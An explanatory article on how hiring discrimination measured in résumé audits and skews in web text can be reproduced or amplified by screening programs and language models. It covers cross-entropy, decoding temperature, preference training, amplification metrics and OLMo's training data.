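# How language models learn bias from hiring records and online text, and whether they amplify it

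## Hiring discrimination and how language models are trained

Algorithmic hiring bias is the tendency of software that screens, ranks or describes job applicants to favour some groups over others by race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Some of this software is built for a narrow task, and an employer or vendor trains it on records of past hiring decisions. Some of it uses large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text how to continue a passage and which companies then turn into assistants. Both kinds of training data come from people and contain traces of discrimination by employers. Researchers disagree about whether a model reproduces that bias at the same strength, amplifies it, reduces it or reverses it. A model might also pick up a bias that was never in the data.

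Telling these apart takes a measurement of the original pattern. For hiring, the best measurements come from experiments on human employers.

### Two experiments on human employers

Labour statistics alone cannot show that employers discriminate. Employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, and these could explain a gap in pay or employment between Black and white workers with the same schooling. A correspondence audit avoids this problem because the researchers write the applications themselves. They make the applications alike in everything except a signal of group membership, usually the name, then send them to real vacancies and count the replies.

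In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported the best-known American example in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They took real résumés from two job sites, removed the names, and moved the Boston résumés to Chicago and vice versa, changing schools and employers to fit. They chose new names from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, picking those much more common in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this test because many people did not recognize them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

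Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. Most advertisements got two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, one résumé was randomly given a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Of the 4,870 résumés, 9.65 per cent of those with white-sounding names received callbacks, compared with 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. The callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applications that get a positive response, was 3.20 percentage points. A white-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience did.

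A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent, but for Black names only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Records of these decisions would therefore show both a lower success rate for Black applicants and a weaker link between their qualifications and their success, and a program trained on the records could learn both patterns.

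Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that their experiment has limits. It measures callbacks, not job offers or wages. It varies names rather than race itself, so some employers may not have inferred an applicant's race, and Black applicants without distinctive names may fare differently. It also covers only jobs advertised in newspapers, though many people find work through acquaintances.

Eighteen years later Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger version, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent many applications to each firm to find out whether discrimination is spread thinly over most companies or concentrated in a few. They chose 108 large employers, nearly all in the Fortune 500 or owned by companies that were, and aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies per firm, each in a different county. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications,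 with one Black name and one white name in each pair, over several days to avoid suspicion. In total they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days employers had contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which applies the paired design to language models in place of hiring managers, gives the 2022 gap as 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation. The original study's main estimate is 2.1 points, both in the abstract and in the regression on all 108 firms. A figure of 1.6 also appears in the original, as one estimate of how widely the gap varies between firms. The difference matters because a language model with a gap of 2.1 points would exaggerate human discrimination by nearly a third if the human gap is 1.6, but match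 it if the human gap is 2.1.

Firms also varied widely around the average. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues could identify 23 companies as discriminating with high confidence. Firms differed even more in how they treated men and women, but the average gap was almost exactly zero because some favoured men and others favoured women. The penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger among women than among men. A hiring tool fitted to one firm's decisions therefore learns that firm's hiring patterns, which may look nothing like the national average.

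Screening algorithms probably did not cause these differences between firms. Kline and colleagues infer this because the gaps varied little with the outside company that ran a firm's hiring website. The experiment is therefore a fairly good, though not pure, baseline for human behaviour.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Both experiments measure what US lawyers call disparate treatment, in which an employer treats two applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everybody in the same way excludes one group more than another. Kline and colleagues describe a 2019 lawsuit of each kind. In the first, staff at two shops of a retail chain told a man that the company did not consider men for its sales jobs. In the second, a trucking company gave every applicant the same physical abilities test, and the Equal Employment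 Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, alleged that the test had a disparate impact on women.

The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, holding that intent did not matter, and Congress later wrote the doctrine into statute (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). To detect disparate impact, an investigator compares selection rates among real applicants. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, which is part of guidelines that date from 1978 and appear in the current code published by the EEOC (2024). A smaller difference can still count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and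 a larger one may not count if it comes from very few applicants. Adverse impact is therefore clearest when the disparity is statistically significant and the impact ratio is below 0.8.

The choice of measure affects how different the two experiments look. The 2004 callback rates give a ratio of 6.45 ÷ 9.65, or about 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold. The 2022 rates give 23.0 ÷ 25.1, or about 0.92, well above it. The gaps in percentage points are closer, at 3.2 and 2.1. The ratios differ mainly because employers in the later experiment replied to a much larger share of applications overall. The 2022 results also show that a selection process can pass the four-fifths rule and still treat identical people differently, since a gap of that size would almost never arise by chance in so large a sample.

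A low impact ratio among real applicants does not prove that anyone treated equally qualified people differently, because the groups may have differed in experience or training. Résumé experiments measure treatment and company selection data measure outcomes, so a hiring tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how these existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. The guidelines behind the four-fifths rule have since lost much of their official support. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they are unconstitutional, reasoning that they exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes whatever the likely intent, and so pushed employers to discriminate by race. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026), the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court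 ruling. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has also sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These changes do not affect how the impact ratio is calculated.

### How a model learns from text and from records

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The developers split a very large corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the correct token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this step across the whole corpus. The model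 learns grammar and facts, such as the capital of France, in this way. It also learns to associate nurses with women, without being told to, if the corpus continues "the nurse picked up" with "her bag" more often than with "his bag", because giving "her" the higher probability reduces its errors.

The corpus is mostly public web pages, along with books, computer code and reference works. News pages feature many politicians, executives, athletes and people accused of crimes. Biographies cover people whom an editor found notable or a company wanted to promote. Forums and social media contain résumé advice and complaints about bosses, as well as jokes, stereotypes and slurs that the developers' filters missed. Job advertisements preserve employers' wording, and Bertrand and Mullainathan note that some advertisements stated racial preferences outright before the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

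Training text does not accurately reflect who holds which jobs, because writers mention what seems worth mentioning and the text spans decades in which the workforce changed. The distortion does not always favor the stereotype. For example, people write "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse" because it seems unnecessary to say that a nurse is a woman.

After pretraining, a model is a base model, which continues text and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers. Then human raters or another program judge which of several answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This makes bias harder to trace to its source, because the examples and judgments reflect the developers' policies on fairness and the raters' tastes, which may differ from what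 appears on the web. When an assistant's output differs from its pretraining text, either stage may be the cause.

Many hiring systems rank résumés using embeddings rather than a model's written verdict. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a document, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system computes one embedding for the job description and one for each résumé, then ranks the résumés by how close they are to the job description. Because embeddings are learned from text, they can reproduce associations in that text. If men's names occur near engineering terms more often than women's names do, a résumé with a man's name may land slightly closer to an engineering job than an otherwise identical résumé with a woman's name.

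Older screening tools learn more directly. The developer supplies past applications and the decisions people made on them, and the program looks for features that predict a positive decision. Given the decisions from the 2004 experiment, it would find that names help predict callbacks, because names did influence them. Deleting names from real records is a weak remedy because other features can act as proxies, which predict a protected characteristic without being one themselves. Membership of a women's club, for example, predicts an applicant's gender.

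### The world, the text and the model's output

A model's bias can be compared with at least two things, the world and the text about the world, and these can differ before any training begins. Whether the model "amplifies" bias therefore depends on the comparison, though people often ask as if there were only one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that women are 30 per cent of working surgeons but only 15 per cent of the surgeons in a model's training text whose sex the text reveals. The shortfall might come from old novels, or from news stories about heads of department. If the model then writes 1,000 short stories about a surgeon and 150 of the surgeons are women, it has matched the share in its training text, which is half the share in the workforce. The training text already exaggerated how few surgeons are women, and training the model did not add to the exaggeration.

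Other outputs are possible, and the verdict on each changes with the reference:

| Women among 1,000 fictional surgeons | Compared with the text (150) | Compared with the workforce (300) | Compared with an equal split (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | exaggerates the male skew | exaggerates it | skewed to men |
| 150 | copies it | exaggerates it | skewed to men |
| 220 | softens it | exaggerates it | skewed to men |
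| 300 | softens it | copies it | skewed to men |
| 600 | reverses it | reverses it | skewed to women |

The reference distribution is the set of figures that a researcher compares the output with. Bias amplification means that the output is more skewed than a stated reference, so the term has no definite meaning without one. For the row with 220 women, two researchers using different references could count correctly and still disagree, with one reporting that the model reduces bias and the other that it amplifies bias.

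Callbacks are harder to fit into this scheme. The two experiments measured gaps of 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points between callback rates for Black and white names, and a web corpus contains no callback rate to compare with these. A researcher can count which words tend to accompany Black and white names in the corpus, but must then assume something about how those associations lead to decisions.

The hiring case is also easier because the law on disparate treatment allows no gap between two applications that differ only in the name. Whether fictional surgeons should mirror the workforce or split evenly, by contrast, depends on what the stories are for. A model that exactly reproduced the human gap in hiring would still discriminate, even though it amplified nothing.

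## How prediction can copy or exaggerate a pattern in text

Pretraining pushes the model to reproduce the frequencies in the text across the whole corpus, and nothing in the procedure favours exaggerating them. When a model's output is more skewed than its training text, the extra skew comes from something else.

### Why copying gives the lowest loss

Pretraining minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the corpus, the training program takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token and reverses the sign. The loss is the sum of these costs:

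L = −Σ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability the model gave that token based on everything before it. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and rises without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose that a phrase about an engineer continues with "he" 70 per cent of the time and with "she" the other 30 per cent. If the model gives "he" a probability of q, the average cost is

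L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.611 at q = 0.7 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. Its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss is lowest. For any other share p, the minimum is at q = p. A model that exaggerates the pattern has a larger loss whenever the rarer word appears. At q = 0.99, the loss on each "she" is 4.6, and the average loss rises to 1.389.

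*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general form of this result, in which the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same.

If training instead rewarded only the share of correct guesses, the best policy would be to answer "he" every time, which would be right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing in proportion to the text would be right only 58 per cent of the time. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) points out that a classifier built purely for accuracy on badly unbalanced data learns to always predict the larger class.

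Real models do not reach the minimum loss in every context. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that a model's confidence can match its accuracy anyway. If a model were 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them, lowering its confidence on all of them would reduce the loss, and training would probably make such a simple change. In tests on models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the confidence of base models matched their accuracy well when they answered in a word or a sentence. It did not match well when models reasoned step by step before answering, or after post-training with reinforcement learning. These questions had correct answers, so the finding extends to pronouns only by analogy. A model whose confidence is right on average over many prompts can also still be wrong about particular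 occupations.

A model that doesn't match the frequencies in its data can produce too little variety or too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. For a 70–30 split, that chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The paper proves that the model's figure cannot differ from the data's by more than the square root of the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. A model that gave "he" 80 per cent in the engineer example would have an excess loss of 0.028, so the two figures could differ by at most 0.17. The actual difference would be 0.10.

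Their experiments support this. They further trained four small assistant models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before that training, three of the four models gave repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did. On programming problems, some models' answers were initially more varied than those of human programmers. More examples from the target population brought both the less varied and the more varied models close to the human level of variety.

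### What writers mention and what they leave out

Even a model that copied the patterns in its text perfectly would pick up writers' habit of leaving out the obvious. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) links this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Researchers call the resulting gap between text and the world "reporting bias", usually citing a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two of their examples. Few people bother to write that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

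The same habit affects what people write about workers. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined captions from LAION, a huge collection of web images. Captions stated the person's gender for 68 per cent of female mechanics but only 30 per cent of male mechanics.

The effect on a count can be large. Suppose that 10 of every 100 mechanics in the pictures are women. About 7 of the women and 27 of the men would have captions that state their gender. Women would then be about 20 per cent of the mechanics whose captions state their gender, about twice their share in the pictures. Among mechanics with no stated gender, they would be only about 5 per cent.

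Pronouns probably follow a different pattern, because a writer can easily leave out the word "female" but would find it hard to write several sentences about somebody without "he" or "she". So the same corpus can make an occupation look more balanced in one kind of phrase than in another, even before a model learns from it.

Larger models may be less prone to repeat some of these distortions. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 amplified reporting bias. When Liu and colleagues asked much larger models for the typical colours of objects, the answers suggested that these models overcome the kinds of reporting bias that come from words merely appearing near each other. The result may not carry over to jobs, because a model can work out a banana's usual colour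 from many indirect mentions, but ordinary prose offers few clues to the percentage of surgeons who are women.

### Turning probabilities into words

Decoding is the separate step that picks a token from the model's probabilities. The simplest method is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Developers usually modify the draw with a setting called temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model has copied the 70–30 split in its text, the chance of "he" becomes

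0.7^(1/T) ÷ (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T))

At temperature 1, the share of "he" is 70 per cent. At 0.7, the odds of "he" against "she" rise from 2.33 to 3.35, and the share of "he" to 77 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100 per cent, the same result as greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word.

| "He" in the text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest word only |
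|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 53% | 54% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Moderate temperatures hardly affect a nearly even split. Greedy decoding erases the minority whether it makes up 48 per cent or 10.

Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to p. If p is 0.9 and "he" has a probability of 92 per cent, "she" can never appear. Researchers routinely use such settings. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) ran three models at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.9, and *How far can bias go?* (2024) included both settings among four when measuring amplification in the open model OLMo.

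Early evidence that decoding matters came from machine translation. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared random sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sentence. When translating from German, the system with sampling produced "she" in 35 per cent of the places where the human translation had it, compared with 4 per cent for the system with beam search. This contrast overstates the effect of decoding, because the researchers gave the beam-search system far less training so that the two would have equal scores on a standard quality measure.

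In a fairer test, on fully trained systems, beam search again favoured whichever gender was more frequent in the training data. It favoured male pronouns in translations into English, but "sie" in translations into German, where the word is very common because it means "they" and "you" as well as "she".

Temperature has smaller effects in recent language models. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 shifted GPT-OSS-20B's pronoun choices only modestly. *SPAGBias* (2026) likewise reports little effect in most of the chat models it covers, although at temperatures near zero even a tiny difference in probability could decide the answer. One likely reason for the small effects is that many assistants already give one pronoun nearly all the probability. For example, a temperature of 0.7 raises a 99 per cent probability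 only to about 99.9 per cent.

Averages can also hide the effect. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the assistant Qwen2.5 write stories about people in 60 occupations. Switching from exact sampling to greedy decoding raised the overall share of female protagonists only from 78.6 to 81.7 per cent. This small rise does not rule out exaggeration within occupations. If one occupation went from 80 per cent women to 100 and another from 20 per cent to zero, the overall share would not change.

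Che and colleagues found a much larger effect in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The default decoder of one such model, LLaDA, proposes a word for every blank and keeps only those with the highest probability. The decoder is therefore less likely to keep a proposed "she" if "he" was the more likely word.

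A second effect comes from the order in which the decoder fills in words. It starts with the positions where the model is most confident, and the words it writes there lean male before any pronoun appears. The model gave a story's manager a 66 per cent chance of being a woman, but the decoder made the manager a woman in only 21 per cent of stories. On prompts where the model was close to evenly split, the male share rose from 55 per cent when the decoder filled in one word per step to 80 per cent when it filled in four.

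### When training rewards preferred answers

Post-training can remove the pressure to copy altogether. Training on example answers still uses cross-entropy, so it pushes the model towards the frequencies in the examples. Training on preferences instead raises the probability of answers with high scores. If developers maximise the score and nothing else, the model ends up giving only the answer that most raters favour, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows for a choice between two answers. They therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Skobelev and colleagues restate the standard formula for the best result under that penalty:

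new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If stories about a male and a female engineer earn the same reward, a 70–30 split in favour of the male story stays the same. A reward advantage of 0.7β for the male story doubles its odds and raises its share to 82 per cent. An advantage of 1.4β for the female story cuts the male share to 37 per cent. The same method can therefore exaggerate a skew or reverse it, depending on which stories the raters prefer.

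Raters may also favour text that sounds familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who called this typicality bias and blamed it for part of the narrowing of models' writing after post-training. Under the formula, if the reward rises with the logarithm of the old probability, the new probabilities are the old ones raised to a power above 1, which has the same effect as a temperature below 1. A model could then exaggerate the majority even at temperature 1. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens with gender and occupation.

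### Unequal error rates

Programs that sort people into categories can exaggerate an imbalance without generating any text. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which named the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to infer the occupation from the rest. Recruiting software might do something similar when it searches the web for surgeons or software engineers.

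Let w be women's share of an occupation, and let r_w and r_m be the proportions of its women and men whom the classifier correctly identifies. Women's share among the people it correctly identifies is

w × r_w ÷ (w × r_w + (1 − w) × r_m)

Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which used only the set of words in each biography, correctly identified 54.5 per cent of the women and 71 per cent of the men. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would have found about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Women's share among correctly identified surgeons therefore fell to 11.6 per cent.

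The formula requires only that the smaller group have the lower identification rate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this was the usual pattern, and that it worked against men in occupations with few men. The pattern makes sense for a program that picks only the most likely label. If a biography could belong to a surgeon or a professor, a woman's name counts as evidence against "surgeon" because women make up a smaller share of surgeons than of professors. The program then discards the less likely answer, as greedy decoding does.

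Swapping the gender words in each biography changed between 4.6 and 12.2 per cent of the predicted occupations, depending on the classifier. Some female surgeons, for example, were classified as professors or physicians until the researchers replaced the female words in their biographies with male ones.

Deleting first names, pronouns and titles reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them, and accuracy stayed about the same. A separate program could still guess the person's gender correctly from the remaining words up to 68.2 per cent of the time in a sample balanced by gender and occupation. Without these markers, the most complex occupation classifier gave more weight to proxies such as the word "women". Some of the remaining difference may reflect real specialisms within an occupation rather than ways of writing.

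The calculation leaves out people the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons. A recruiter would also see them, so the share of women in the results could differ from 11.6 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated use, where each round drew only on the people correctly identified in the previous one. Even if the two rates stayed fixed, a second round would reduce women's share of surgeons from 11.6 to about 9.2 per cent.

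### Two ways to measure amplification

The best-known early measure of bias amplification comes from image recognition. Zhao and colleagues trained a program to label an activity in a photograph along with the person doing it. For each activity o and gender g, they calculated a bias score from the counts c:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

Women were the cooks in 66 per cent of the training images of cooking. In the program's labels for new images, the figure was 84 per cent, so the score rose by 0.18. Zhao and colleagues summarised each system by averaging the change in share for whichever gender had more than half the training images of an activity or object. The average rise was 0.050 across 212 activities, and 0.036 in a second system covering 66 kinds of object. For activities that were already very lopsided, the average rise was larger, at 0.072. But the skew grew for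 fewer than half of the activities.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found faults in this measure that changed the conclusion. One was that it ignored base rates. In the object images, men appeared in 56 per cent of the pictures with an oven, so the measure treated ovens as associated with men. But men were about 71 per cent of the people in the whole collection, so ovens were actually associated with women. When the program exaggerated that association, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

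The old measure also does not distinguish between two kinds of error. A program may wrongly report a keyboard in a picture of a man, or wrongly report a man in a picture with a keyboard. For example, men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70 per cent in the training data to 83 per cent in one program's predictions. The rise came from the program's errors about gender. It reported too many men in pictures with keyboards, but too few keyboards in pictures of men.

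Wang and Russakovsky's replacement gives a separate score for each direction:

BiasAmp = (1 ÷ number of group–task pairs) × Σ [yΔ − (1 − y)Δ]

For errors that run from group to task, Δ is the rate at which the program predicts a task for a group minus the true rate for that group. For errors in the other direction, Δ compares the predicted and true shares of the group among examples of the task. The value of y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than by chance, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore counts both an increase in a positive association and a further fall in a negative one, which the old measure ignored. The group-to-task score fits a hiring program that infers suitability for a job, while the task-to-group score fits a model that chooses a pronoun for a surgeon.

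The amplification that Zhao and colleagues reported for objects depended largely on the program's cut-off for labelling someone a man. The program labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men when only 71.2 per cent were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two percentages matched, the original measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001 without any retraining.

They also applied their own measure to FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Its pronoun choices for a set of occupations scored +0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against English Wikipedia and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The model's output was the same in all three comparisons.

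### Model size, training time and easy clues

Zhao and colleagues had shown amplification in particular systems but had not explained when it occurs. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built an artificial case in which they could control the bias. They randomly divided ordinary image collections into two classes, for example by putting half of the object types in each. Then they inverted the colours of some images to create two groups with no natural connection to the classes. In one setting, they inverted 20 per cent of the images in one class and 80 per cent in the other.

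A program that used only the colours would be right 80 per cent of the time. It would put every inverted image in the same class, so an 80 per cent association in the data would become 100 per cent in the predictions. Programs behaved somewhat like this early in training, when they had learned to use the colours but could not yet recognise the objects well. Amplification then declined as they got better at recognising the objects, but rose slightly near the end.

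To check the explanation, Hall and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the program had to predict whether an image was inverted and the objects formed the groups. The program learned the relevant feature first, and its early predictions understated the bias in the data. In another experiment, they blended two images, one showing the class and the other the group. The program amplified the bias when the group was easier to see than the class.

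Small networks amplified bias a lot, probably because they relied on the easy clue. Amplification fell as networks grew, then rose again in the largest ones, which could use the group as an additional clue to increase their confidence. More training data generally reduced amplification, but networks trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not learned the association. Amplification was weakly linked to overconfidence.

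In a résumé, a name is easier to identify than skill, so a screening program might show the same pattern. This is an extrapolation, because Hall and colleagues tested only two-way image classification and list language modelling among the areas that still need study. The V-shape in particular is weak evidence about language models, which are much larger and learn from a different kind of data.

### Comparing like with like

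Later work on image generators showed that part of the measured amplification can come from how generated images are compared with training images. Seshadri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in 62 occupations, using prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the percentage of women in the generated images with the percentage in training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. On average, the percentage was 12.6 points further from 50% in the generated images.

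But most of the training captions stated the person's gender, especially for women in male-dominated jobs, while the prompts never did. Among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10 per cent showed women, the same share as in the generated images. Women were 25 per cent of all the training images of engineers, so comparing the generated images with the full set makes amplification look strong.

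Leaving out the captions that stated gender lowered the average amplification to 8.7 points. Selecting captions worded like the prompts lowered it to 6.8, and doing both lowered it to 4.4. Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch entirely by using the training captions as prompts, and found minimal amplification.

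## Comparing training text, labour statistics and model output

Researchers compared associations in text with labour statistics long before anyone could search the full training text of a modern language model. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan reported in *Science* that embeddings learned from ordinary text contain human-like biases. Their Word Embedding Association Test measures whether a set of words, such as occupations, lies closer to male words or to female words. In 2018 Nikhil Garg and colleagues used embeddings to trace gender and ethnic stereotypes through a century of text, and found that the associations followed census figures on who held which jobs.

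A correlation of this kind does not measure exaggeration. If a model doubled every occupation's distance from an even split between men and women, its correlation with the census would stay the same. Embedding scores also have no natural conversion into percentages of workers, and *How far can bias go?* cites evidence that these scores may correlate only weakly with a model's behaviour in practical tasks.

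In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues used percentages to compare model output with labour statistics. They collected 396,000 completions from the small version of GPT-2, which was then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The prompts were sentence openings such as "The woman works as a", some with an ethnicity, religion or other trait added. They matched 44 of the 50 most common jobs in the completions to US labour figures for 2019.

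For most jobs, the share of women in GPT-2's output was close to the real share, and its errors were usually towards an equal split between men and women. It overstated the share of women by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they were less than a quarter of the workforce, and understated it by 6.5 points where they were more than three-quarters. By this measure, GPT-2 did not exaggerate occupational segregation, the sorting of men and women into different jobs.

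The model did exaggerate how concentrated women are in a few jobs. Five jobs made up 41 per cent of its completions about women, while the five most common jobs employ 17 per cent of American women. For men the figures were 24 and 14 per cent. (The article's text gives the workforce figure for men as 10 per cent, but the five jobs in its table add up to 14.) About 11 per cent of the women in the completions were nurses, compared with about 4 per cent of women in the workforce.

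The two findings are compatible because a model can write about too many nurses of both sexes without changing the balance between male and female nurses. Kirk and colleagues supplied equal numbers of men and women in their prompts and then rescaled the counts to match the real workforce, so they could not test whether GPT-2 would write about too few women when given only a job title.

Kirk and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 understated how segregated jobs are by gender because news and social media give extra attention to exceptions, such as men who work as nurses. To explain why GPT-2 gave women a narrow range of jobs, they cited an earlier finding that, in a collection of news and web text, mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Both explanations are plausible, but Kirk and colleagues did not check either against GPT-2's training text,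 which OpenAI has not released in full.

### Counting occupations in OLMo's training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, so researchers can compare the models with the text they learned from. *How far can bias go?*, a 2024 preprint, made this comparison for the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues published the work at the LREC conference in May 2026.

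For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus of about three trillion tokens. They looked for sentences that contained the occupation and a word from either a list of 15 female terms, such as "she" and "wife", or a list of 15 male terms. They discarded texts with terms from both lists or from neither.

The researchers then prompted three versions of OLMo: the base model, a version tuned on example answers (called SFT, for supervised fine-tuning), and an Instruct version trained further on preferences. They used 23 prompts, some neutral, some flattering and some unflattering, and took 50 outputs for each combination of occupation, prompt and decoding setting. The preprint reports over 16 million outputs in total, but 220 occupations, 23 prompts, four decoding settings, three models and 50 outputs multiply to only about 3 million.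 The discrepancy probably matters little for the averages, since either number is very large.

In OLMo's training text, women outnumbered men in only 28 of the 220 occupations. Homemaker had the highest share of women, at 84.8 per cent. Women's overall share was lower than in US labour statistics, so the text overstated men's presence in the workforce.

To summarise the skew, the preprint uses a stereotype score. With two genders and an even split as the reference, it reduces to the average distance of women's share from one half:

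STA = (1 ÷ number of occupations) × Σ |wₒ − 0.5|

Here wₒ is women's share of the gendered mentions of occupation o. The score is 0 if every occupation is evenly split and 0.5 if each occupation's gendered mentions are all of one gender. A score of 0.25 means a typical split of 75 to 25.

| | Stereotype score | Change in score from the text | Average change in women's share from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
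| Dolma text | 0.25 | – | – |
| OLMo base model | 0.35 | +0.10 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo SFT | 0.21 | −0.04 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo Instruct | 0.25 | 0 | +27.1 points |

The base model was more skewed than its training text and wrote about women even less often. Tuning it on example answers raised women's share and brought the average occupation closer to balance. After preference training, the model's skew score exactly matched the training text's, but women were now the majority in most occupations in its output.

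### Why equal scores can mean opposite things

The score ignores whether a job leans towards men or women. If women are 10 per cent of carpenters and 40 per cent of teachers in a text, and 60 per cent of carpenters and 90 per cent of teachers in a model's output, both score 0.25, because the distances from one half are 0.4 and 0.1 in each case. The model has raised women's share of both jobs by 50 points, but the gap between the jobs is still 30 points.

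OLMo Instruct went further. In Dolma, the scores and changes in share imply that healthcare support jobs were almost evenly split between women and men, and that women were about 13 per cent of construction workers. In Instruct's output, women were about 87 per cent of healthcare support workers and 27 per cent of construction workers, so the gap between the two sectors grew from about 37 points to about 60. A falling score can be misleading. In engineering, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.20, which looks like a modest improvement, but women's share rose from about 19 per cent to about 70.

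Opposite leanings also seem to cancel out within sectors. The preprint gives the cleaning sector a score of only 0.02 in the training text, but one of the sector's four occupations is homemaker. With women at 84.8 per cent, homemaker is 0.348 away from an even split, which would give the sector an average of at least 0.087 even if the other three occupations were perfectly balanced. The researchers most likely averaged the shares first, so that female homemakers offset male janitors. The 22 sector scores for the text also average about 0.20, below the overall 0.25, as expected if leanings cancelled within sectors but not in the overall figure. A low sector score in this study is therefore weak evidence that the jobs in the sector are balanced.

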